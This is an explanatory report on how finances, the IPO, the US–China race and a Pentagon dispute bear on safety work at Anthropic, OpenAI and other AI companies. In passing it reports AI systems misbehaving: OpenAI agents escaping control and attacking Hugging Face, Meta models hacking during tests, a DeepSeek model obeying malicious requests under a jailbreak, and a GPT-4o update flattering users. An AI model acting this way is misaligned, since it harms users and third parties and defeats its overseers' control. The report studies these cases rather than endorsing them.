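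Anthropic's annualised revenue, its current pace of sales extended to a full year, was $81 billion on 31 October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). A year of sales at that pace would leave at most $11 billion after the $70 billion or more due for computing power. Partner fees and marketing, which took about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, would come to about $15 billion, and Anthropic would still have to pay its staff. It can borrow to cover part of the gap, but it needs revenue to grow to pay for what it has already ordered.

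Growth depends on new models. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, quote Anthropic's statement that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is "inherent to remaining at the frontier". Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, attributes the slowdown partly to users' disappointment with several recent Claude models when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had impressed them, though growth usually slows as a company gets larger.

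Losing a few customers could greatly reduce Anthropic's revenue. Two customers without long-term contracts supplied nearly a quarter of it in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* names SpaceX and Microsoft among the customers Anthropic relies on. SpaceX owns xAI and Microsoft develops its own models, so both have ready alternatives if Claude falls behind.

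Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion in convertible notes to Broadcom to cover lease payments. UA.News reports that the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement. On the full amount, that would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest. Broadcom could also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, which would dilute the other shareholders.

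### What a six-week postponement might cost

The published figures allow a rough estimate of what it would cost Anthropic to hold back a finished model for six weeks. The result is arithmetic, not a figure from the company, and it rests on these assumptions:

- With the new model on sale, annualised revenue would rise by $10 billion a month, as it did in October. Without it, revenue would stay flat.
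- Anthropic keeps 66 cents of each extra dollar after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing, which is Tom's Hardware's estimate for the first half of 2026.
- Its computing commitments are the same whether or not it waits.
- The count covers one year from the planned release date.

Six weeks is about 1.4 months, so when the model comes out, annualised revenue is $13.8 billion lower than it would have been. The shortfall averages half that over the six weeks, so the lost revenue is ½ × $13.8 billion × 6/52, or $0.8 billion. Most of the possible loss comes after the release and depends on how quickly sales catch up.

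| After the late release | Lost revenue in the year | Loss after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Sales catch up at once | $0.8 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Sales catch up steadily over six months | $4.3 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Sales stay six weeks behind all year | $13.0 billion | $8.6 billion |

Anthropic would owe about $8 billion for computing power during the six weeks whether or not it waited, so that bill is not a cost of waiting. The commitment still matters because Anthropic cannot reduce the bill to match its lower income. If it also had to pay for the chips that would have served the extra customers, it would lose 81 cents of each dollar of lost revenue instead of 66, and the largest loss would be $10.6 billion.

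The assumption about growth probably overstates the cost of delay. Anthropic had released a new model, Opus 5.5, just before October, and some of that month's growth would have happened without the release. Anthropic also writes in its filing that customers want more computing power than it has. If its chips are already in full use, it can sell much of the same capacity through older models while the new one is delayed. A company that pauses training rather than a release might even earn more for a while, since it could use the idle chips to serve paying customers. It would lose revenue later, when its next model was late.

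A delay could reduce the company's valuation by more than the lost sales. If every future profit arrived six weeks late and investors wanted a return of 10% a year, the company would be worth about 1.1% less, or about $16 billion on a valuation of $1.5 trillion. This loss overlaps with the lost sales, so the two should not be added together. Shares would fall much further if investors decided that the company had permanently lost customers to a rival. If every company paused at once, customers would have no newer model to switch to, and most of the loss would come from profits arriving later.

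Investors seem to care about the pace of development. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that Anthropic's owners hoped for a valuation of over $2 trillion, based on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue in 2028. It also reports that AI shares fell sharply after Amodei called on 12 September for companies to slow down and the leaders of OpenAI and xAI agreed. The fall may have been a reaction to those statements, though share prices can move for several reasons.

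### What Anthropic told investors about safety

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages and include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The length is weak evidence of candour. Companies commonly list every risk they can think of, partly because shareholders may sue over one they left out. The passages on what safety costs the business are more informative.

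According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic describes safety work as "resource-intensive" and tells investors that the returns on it are unclear. It says it has to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. It also acknowledges that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. An investor could take this as a warning that safety may reduce profits, or that Anthropic may not do enough safety work.

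Neglecting safety would also cost money. Anthropic may discover a model's dangerous abilities only after releasing it, and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense", according to the filing quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, told the Los Angeles Times that misbehaving models raise doubts about whether AI companies can grow as planned. Anthropic says it believes the market will reward safe systems.

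The filing also gives reason to doubt that the market will do so for the largest risks. CBS News quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic accident. After such an accident, *s*, the share of the damage that the company pays for in the earlier example, would be very small.

Mowshowitz, in thezvi, reads the filing as a retreat. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He says it presents pacing as something the whole industry must do together, and tells investors it will lose to rivals if it does not use AI to build better AI. Some critics also thought it inconsistent for Anthropic to release Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for a slowdown. According to Dagens PS, Anthropic replied that the call concerned future models able to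 automate AI research completely, not the models it sells today. That answer is coherent, but it also lets the company keep its current products on schedule.

### The listing and the shares that staff own

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the planned range of $70 to $78. Orders exceeded $500 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. There was little sign in this demand that investors would pay less because the company must weigh a public mission alongside their returns, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that some might. The offering raised $81.3 billion at first, and $93.5 billion once the banks had used their option to buy more shares. A private sale brought in another $26 billion. Its buyers included Nvidia, Broadcom and Google, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic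 tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). All three sell chips or computing power to AI companies, so they can profit from Anthropic's spending as well as from its shares.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). On 24 November they closed at $81.91, below the offer price for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* lists possible explanations, including a wider fall in technology shares, doubts about future profits and the large number of new shares. The evidence does not show how much each contributed to the fall, or what investors thought of the training delay that Anthropic announced soon after listing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal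 after record listing* notes that Facebook's shares fell below their offer price on their second trading day and that such a start is a poor guide to later performance.

These share price movements also change employees' wealth. AI companies pay people partly in shares, or in options to buy shares at a fixed price, which employees usually earn over several years. A hypothetical engineer with 10,000 Anthropic shares would have had $971,700 at the close on the first day of trading and $819,100 three trading days later. The Korea Times reports that the seven founders together own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price.

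Staff who own shares have roughly the same interests as any other shareholder. Someone who decides whether test results are good enough for a release may therefore gain personally if it goes ahead, but would also lose money if a scandal lowered the share price.

Rules on when employees can sell shares can strengthen the incentive. Some Anthropic employees could sell part of their holdings from the first day of trading, and The Straits Times reports that the company ties later sales to its earnings announcements. Staff who want to sell at those times have reason to hope for good news shortly beforehand. Some have pledged shares to charity, which weakens the personal motive, though they too have more to give when the price is high. People who have already sold enough shares, however, can afford to object or resign. None of this proves that anyone has rushed a release to get rich.

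### Companies that pay for AI in other ways

OpenAI filed confidentially for its own listing in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said it would not happen that year, citing safety concerns, according to Business Today. Tom's Hardware places the decision amid widespread doubts about an AI bubble, and both motives could have played a part. By staying private, OpenAI avoids a daily share price and detailed public accounts, but it still has to persuade investors to fund its spending. In late 2025 it had $1.4 trillion in spending commitments and about $20 billion in annualised revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. Its commitments were about 70 times its revenue, while Anthropic's commitments of $895.4 billion are about 11 times its annualised revenue in October 2026. The ratios come from different dates and probably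 count different things, but OpenAI was then relying even more heavily on growth.

Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so they can delay a model more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI can. If their next model is six weeks late, advertising still covers their bills. They still have reasons to hurry, because people may take their questions to a rival's chatbot instead of a search engine, and shareholders want results from very large spending on data centres.

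A well-funded company can also put pressure on its competitors. After Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and told staff to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of projects such as advertising and shopping tools. Secure funding does not guarantee that a company will be careful, either, since Meta has also reported hacking by its models during tests.

### When money buys patience

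Amodei argues that the new capital makes Anthropic safer. On the day of its IPO, he promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems were safe. He also said that the company would not bend to business or political pressure and that its improved finances strengthened its resolve, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

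For a delay of weeks or months, the figures support him. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available bank credit on 30 September, and the share sales raised about $118 billion more before fees. Even with no revenue, the total would cover its scheduled computing payments for more than two years, though not its wages and other costs. The largest loss in the example, $8.6 billion, is about 3% of that total. A company in this position cannot plausibly say that six more weeks of testing would ruin it. Outside shareholders also could not use their votes to force it to release a model, because the founders control just over half of the votes on ordinary matters.

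Cash reserves are less help during a long period without growth. After the first 12 months, Anthropic still has about $380 billion to pay by 2030, or more than $100 billion a year, and sales at their October pace would not cover that. Lenders may also become less willing to extend credit when revenue disappoints. A company that has already spent its cash would be even less able to sustain such a period.

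Having capital also does not stop a rival from using the time to get ahead, and it pays for safety only if the people in charge spend it that way. The training delay that Anthropic announced after its listing fits Amodei's claim, but waiting was easy then because the company had just raised money from the share sale.

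## How rivalry between states and the pursuit of political power weigh on safety

A company with enough cash to wait may still think waiting is wrong, because a Chinese rival could use the time to catch up. Its government may press it to drop a safeguard, and the company's leaders may want the power that controlling the most capable AI would bring. More money does not remove these pressures, and some of them come with a moral argument for haste.

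### The case for staying ahead of China

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, argues that democracies have to lead in AI because of what authoritarian governments would do with it. Autocrats have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and AI could do much of that work. AI could also change the military balance, since a government could start using a new hacking or drone-coordination skill within weeks. Anthropic's example is its own Mythos Preview, a model that finds software weaknesses and combines them into attacks. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had time to prepare.

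In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares advanced chips among its members, denies them to adversaries, and makes membership attractive enough that other countries eventually join. On 30 November 2026 he wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons included the danger of authoritarian states developing advanced AI first, the benefits of AI, and his belief that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

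Anthropic also expects a neck-and-neck race to make companies in both countries test models less before release and to make governments reluctant to regulate. This agrees with the race models, in which a leader with a larger lead can take more precautions. The paper also says that only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of last year. In US government tests, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. If careless companies would take the lead from careful ones, a unilateral slowdown could make the world less safe.

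*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that being authoritarian at home does not make a country dangerous to others, and points out that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from their government's use of AI. This is a fair criticism of any argument that rests only on a country's form of government. But Anthropic also cites China's conduct abroad, including hacking foreign governments and companies and exporting surveillance technology to other autocrats. Even if this evidence is sound, it supports keeping a lead over China, and a company would still have to show that a particular safety measure would lose that lead.

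### How much delay the lead allows

Anthropic estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but calls such estimates uncertain. It thinks the US could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by enforcing chip controls more tightly and stopping distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, though it says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

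The AI Futures Project, whose risk scenario Gan used, has estimated how much various forms of pacing would delay AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the group's projections for a proposal by Amodei, which would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. If the rule took effect in January 2027 and covered even small improvements, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Amodei has committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day wait, which would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept to it throughout. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

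Under the same model, a six-week delay to a training run, such as the one Anthropic announced after its listing, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Even if the true figure were several times higher, competition with China would be a poor reason to refuse such a delay.

The longer waiting period is a harder case. If Chinese companies continued at full speed, a five-month delay would use up most of a six-month US lead, though a lead of 12 to 24 months would easily cover it. But Chinese companies might slow down too. If they stay close partly by copying American models, as Anthropic says, slower American progress would give them less to copy.

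Ordinary safety rules would probably set the US back much less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the specific measures safety advocates want would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2%, while the US starts with ten times as much computing power as China. A 2% loss would reduce that advantage from 10 times to 9.8 times. The percentages are rough judgements, and the US has so far led by only months despite its large advantage in computing power. But that mismatch suggests that copying and chip smuggling affect the lead far more than the time companies spend on testing.

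Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about how safe is safe enough. He reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the US could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align an AI system far more capable than people. On that timeline, even a 24-month lead would be too short, and the US would probably need an agreement with China.

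He recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time and convince China that the US is serious, then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The US would resume only if China was determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. This fallback accepts much of the China argument, but only after an attempt at a deal. Anthropic's paper instead predicts that negotiation will work best when the US has a large lead. Neither side can point to a comparable negotiation that settles the matter. The disagreement about how much extra time alignment needs is just as important, because a national lead could provide one or two years but no plausible lead could provide ten.

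President Donald Trump disagrees that such time is needed. On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for pacing, he told reporters that "negative forces" were behind the concerns and were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to the Hindustan Times. His administration argues that American dominance over China in AI is paramount. If Trump is right about the danger, guardrails bring little benefit, and even a small loss of speed is hard to justify. But his case depends on a confident prediction that the harms won't happen, which he made only two months after OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents.

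The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. On 25 September, after Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with a further exchange due by November. The channel could keep an accident from turning into a military crisis. But it does not limit how fast either country builds or let either verify that the other has slowed down, and such verification appears essential in the pacing models.

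### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

A government that wants to win such a race may also object when a company limits what its models can do. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed.

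Anthropic's reasons concerned both rights and reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that US law already lets the government buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought fully autonomous weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence, but said today's models were too unreliable to control them. He added that the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work together on the problem.

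On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

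Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even unrelated business, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March. By Amodei's account, no American company had received the designation before. Hours after the break, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

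The government argued that soldiers could not depend on a supplier that might interfere. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude mid-operation and had demanded a role in approving operations. He later said Anthropic had stated at a December meeting that the department would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) defends the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a vendor the military depends on creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses.

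This argument has a democratic principle behind it, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company who decides what the army may do. That principle supports buying from another supplier, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the department switch. But it does not obviously justify forbidding private firms to deal with Anthropic.

### What the courts decided and what it cost

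Hegseth had issued designations under two laws, and different courts heard the challenges to them. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck one down on 27 August, concluding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She found that once Claude was in service, Anthropic could neither see how the department used it nor shut it down, and that only the contract enforced the two limits. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract.

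An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read this second law as requiring only a reasonable finding of risk, whether or not the supplier meant harm. The dissenting judge thought it also required malicious intent. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at another agency and that Anthropic had objected to a potential military operation. Lin had given both episodes little weight, because Anthropic had resolved the refusals and Amodei had told the department that he had no objection to the operation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority also found that the department had acted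 because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI safety.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse expects the court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The second designation remains in force for now. The day after Anthropic's stock market debut, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

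Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That estimate comes from a litigant, and the company had reason to sound calmer with its customers. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told them in March that the formal designation didn't affect the vast majority of them, because it covered only work done directly under Defense Department contracts. Both statements could be true, because Hegseth's announcement had gone much further than the formal designation. Anthropic still went on to have a record stock market listing, but a smaller company that depended on defence work might not have survived, and its managers would know that before they refused.

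The dispute was about how a customer could use a finished model, so it gives little direct evidence about pressure on testing. The appeals ruling bears more directly on alignment. By Mondaq's account, the majority accepted that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company did nothing further to the model. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the same reasoning against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A company that trains a model to refuse some requests must now consider that a government customer may treat the refusals as a security risk.

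Officials also kept using the technology they had condemned. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying Mythos by April. A company whose model the government badly wants can apparently refuse more of the government's demands than other companies can, which gives even a cautious company a reason to stay at the frontier.

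Hegseth had demanded that Anthropic put fewer limits on how a customer used Claude. In June 2026, the US government also limited who could be a customer, by restricting exports of the company's models. An export restriction can keep a dangerous capability from hostile actors, but it also takes away income that the company needs to pay for computing. A company under both kinds of pressure has a strong incentive to stay on good terms with officials, whether or not their demands make its models safer.

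### Control of AI as a prize

People who build very capable AI may also want to control it, or at least to keep it from someone they trust less. Correspondence made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that the company's founders had this fear from the beginning. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly develop advanced AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. This argument has the same form as the one about China, but the rival is a company instead of a country.

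Two years later, the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and the fear was now about Musk. He wanted initial control of the company, though he wrote that this would change quickly. Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, replied in September 2017 that the proposed structure could give Musk absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most work. He reminded Musk that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". He also asked Altman why being chief executive mattered so much to him and how it related to his political goals.

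The founders' letters were written during a negotiation and later selected by lawyers, so they are an imperfect guide to anyone's motives. But they show that, years before OpenAI had a product to sell, its founders did not trust one another with the power they expected it to have. In the race models, such distrust raises enmity, and a founder who fears a rival's dictatorship will accept more risk than one who fears only lost sales.

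After warning about authoritarian states in a January essay, Amodei named AI companies, including his own, as "the next tier of risk", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). These companies control the data centres, know best how to use the models, and in some cases could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. In his June essay, Amodei worried that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of such AI, and called for checks on both. His argument for democratic leadership therefore doesn't justify unchecked power for any democratic government or for Anthropic.

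The companies and their owners also spend money to shape the rules that would check them. Leading the Future, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, now OpenAI's president. The group wants one set of national rules instead of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill.

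On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic has also backed state laws that require companies to disclose their safety practices. In June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on model testing and job losses. The proposals would let the government block the release of a dangerous model. Critics suspect that such rules would also shut out smaller rivals. A donor's interest does not settle which policy is better, and supporters of Leading the Future can argue that a patchwork of state laws would slow useful products without making anyone safer.

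These sums are small beside what the rules could cost. Anthropic's $20 million is little more than two hours of revenue at its October pace. In the earlier estimate, even the cheapest six-week delay to a new model cost about $0.5 billion, four times the $125 million that Leading the Future raised in 2025. A company that expected a law to impose one such delay could expect to profit from spending $125 million to defeat it, even if it put the chance of success only slightly above one in four.

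## What the pressure has done to testing, staffing, spending and release

Competition, unpaid bills and politics give AI companies reasons to skimp on safety, but those reasons don't prove that they have done so. The record since 2023 includes an apparently broken promise, hurried tests and a run of resignations, but also pauses and withheld models that delayed the companies and probably cost them money. Commercial pressure is a documented cause in only a few of these cases. In the others, people infer it from the timing or rely on the accounts of former employees.

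### A promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. That month, about half a dozen people who knew the team's work told the magazine Fortune that the team's share had never come close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power.

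The evidence that the team was neglected is fairly strong, because one of its leaders and several anonymous insiders described the same shortage. The cause is less certain. Leike blamed the company's focus on products, but Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and that quarrel may have reduced the team's influence.

OpenAI had also promised less than many readers assumed. The 20% applied to the computing power it had in mid-2023, not to any it acquired later. If its computing power grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total.

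### Less time for testing

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023. People involved in the testing blamed competition, while OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. Both explanations could be true, since software can put thousands of standard questions to a model overnight. But automated tests do little to find abilities that nobody has thought to test for, and one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the work.

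CNBC heard similar accounts in May 2025 from more than a dozen AI professionals, some of them former employees of the large companies. They described tightening deadlines and a fear of falling behind, and industry experts said companies were taking more shortcuts in testing. James White of CalypsoAI, which audits the safety of AI models, said newer models were easier to trick into giving harmful answers. He has tested many of them, though his firm also gains business when people worry about AI safety. Other parts of CNBC's account concern research in general, such as Meta moving computing power and staff from its long-term research unit to its product group. That move shows a change in commercial priorities, but the unit was not a safety team.

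Google released Gemini 2.5 in March 2025 but took weeks to publish its model card, the document that describes a model's limitations and potential dangers. A month before the release, Google co-founder Sergey Brin had urged AI staff in a memo to "turbocharge" their work and stop "building nanny products". The memo is good evidence that Brin wanted more speed, but it does not explain why the card was late.

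In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, despite its own testers' doubts. The update made the model flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI had started to use users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and people tend to approve of being agreed with. Before release, the standard tests looked fine and a trial group of users liked the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt "off". OpenAI trusted the users' approval over the testers' impressions. It withdrew the update within days and later wrote that releasing it had been "the wrong call".

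OpenAI's account shows how a commercial measure can override a safety concern without anyone deciding to neglect safety. A company that competes for users will naturally measure what they like, and a few testers with a vague worry and no numbers will have trouble delaying a release that scores well on those measures. OpenAI also had no specific test for flattery before this release, so it failed partly because it lacked information about the problem.

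Anthropic has had lapses too. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without completing a step it had promised in the first version of its safety framework, although Anthropic said a later version had replaced that promise. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months while the filters against biological weapons were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the same report, Anthropic downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February.

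METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, and METR thought the small sample and the framing of the questions made the results poor evidence of the overall risk. Haste could have caused the weak analysis, but so could the difficulty of measuring a new kind of risk.

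### The people who left

At the end of July 2026, OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. Senior staff on other teams took over areas such as biological and cyber risks. The head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, and the ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, had also recently left. OpenAI described the cuts as streamlining ahead of its planned stock market listing, after Altman had asked staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

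A commercial cause is better documented here than in most cases because OpenAI itself gave a business reason. By then it had known for more than a week that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It is unclear whether OpenAI did less safety work as a result. Specialists inside each team may spot problems that a central group would miss, but a central group is more independent of the people trying to ship a product. By August OpenAI was moving staff and other resources towards safety.

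Two researchers resigned publicly in the same week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril". He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions, including inside the company, but he did not identify a particular decision. Anthropic thanked him for his work and noted that he had not been in charge of safety across the company.

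Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in the New York Times that people had confided fears and beliefs to the chatbot, and that advertising revenue would tempt the company to exploit what it knew about them. OpenAI has said that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it keeps conversations private from advertisers. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow those rules, but worried that the same incentive would lead the company to weaken them later.

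Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, he wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" and that AI could kill humanity by the end of the decade. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, which suggests he meant it. Amodei published his call for slower development within days, though there is no sign he was responding to Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of such a catastrophe at more than 10%, has stayed at Anthropic. People with similar fears can evidently disagree about whether working at the company makes the outcome better or worse.

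Resignations are a poor guide to how often a company cuts corners. People who leave in protest are not typical of the staff, and those who stay may keep quiet to protect their jobs and shares. Public statements by those who resign also contain few details that an outsider could check. Leike, however, described a shortage of computing power, so his departure is stronger evidence of neglect than the more alarming letters that came later.

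### What the percentages measure

A figure for safety spending would be more useful than impressions of a company's culture. Anthropic's September draft prospectus gives no such figure, according to the Hindustan Times. But earlier that month the company had published the share of its computing power used for safety work.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research computing power went to safety work. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the share at about 6% in a sample week of July, and at 12% for research carried out by AI itself. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that the week ran from 13 to 20 July and that safety work included alignment, evaluations and interpretability, the study of what happens inside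 a model.

OpenAI says its new system for monitoring the riskiest work adds about 20% to the computing power needed for whatever it covers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The company says it will not pass the extra cost on to customers. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety in August. The company is also said to have moved 5 to 10% of its computing power to safety, but that percentage is hearsay unless it can be traced to a statement by OpenAI.

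| Figure | Percentage of what | What the company spends it on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20%, 2023 | The computing power it had secured by July 2023 | Research on controlling very capable AI, over four years |
| Anthropic's 6%, July 2026 | Its computing power for AI research in one week | Work that mainly serves safety |
| Anthropic's 12%, July 2026 | Its computing power for research by AI agents in that week | Work that mainly serves safety |
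| OpenAI's 20%, August 2026 | The computing cost of the work it monitors | Monitoring that work |
| OpenAI's 5–10%, August 2026 (unconfirmed) | Presumably all its computing power | Safety work that it added by taking computing from other uses |

Anthropic's 6% is the share of its computing power that it uses for safety, while OpenAI's reported 5 to 10% is an increase in that share, so the two can't be compared directly. An increase of 7 percentage points, for example, could take a company from 1% to 8% or from 20% to 27%. The two figures probably also have different denominators, because Anthropic left out the computing power it uses to serve customers and OpenAI may have included it.

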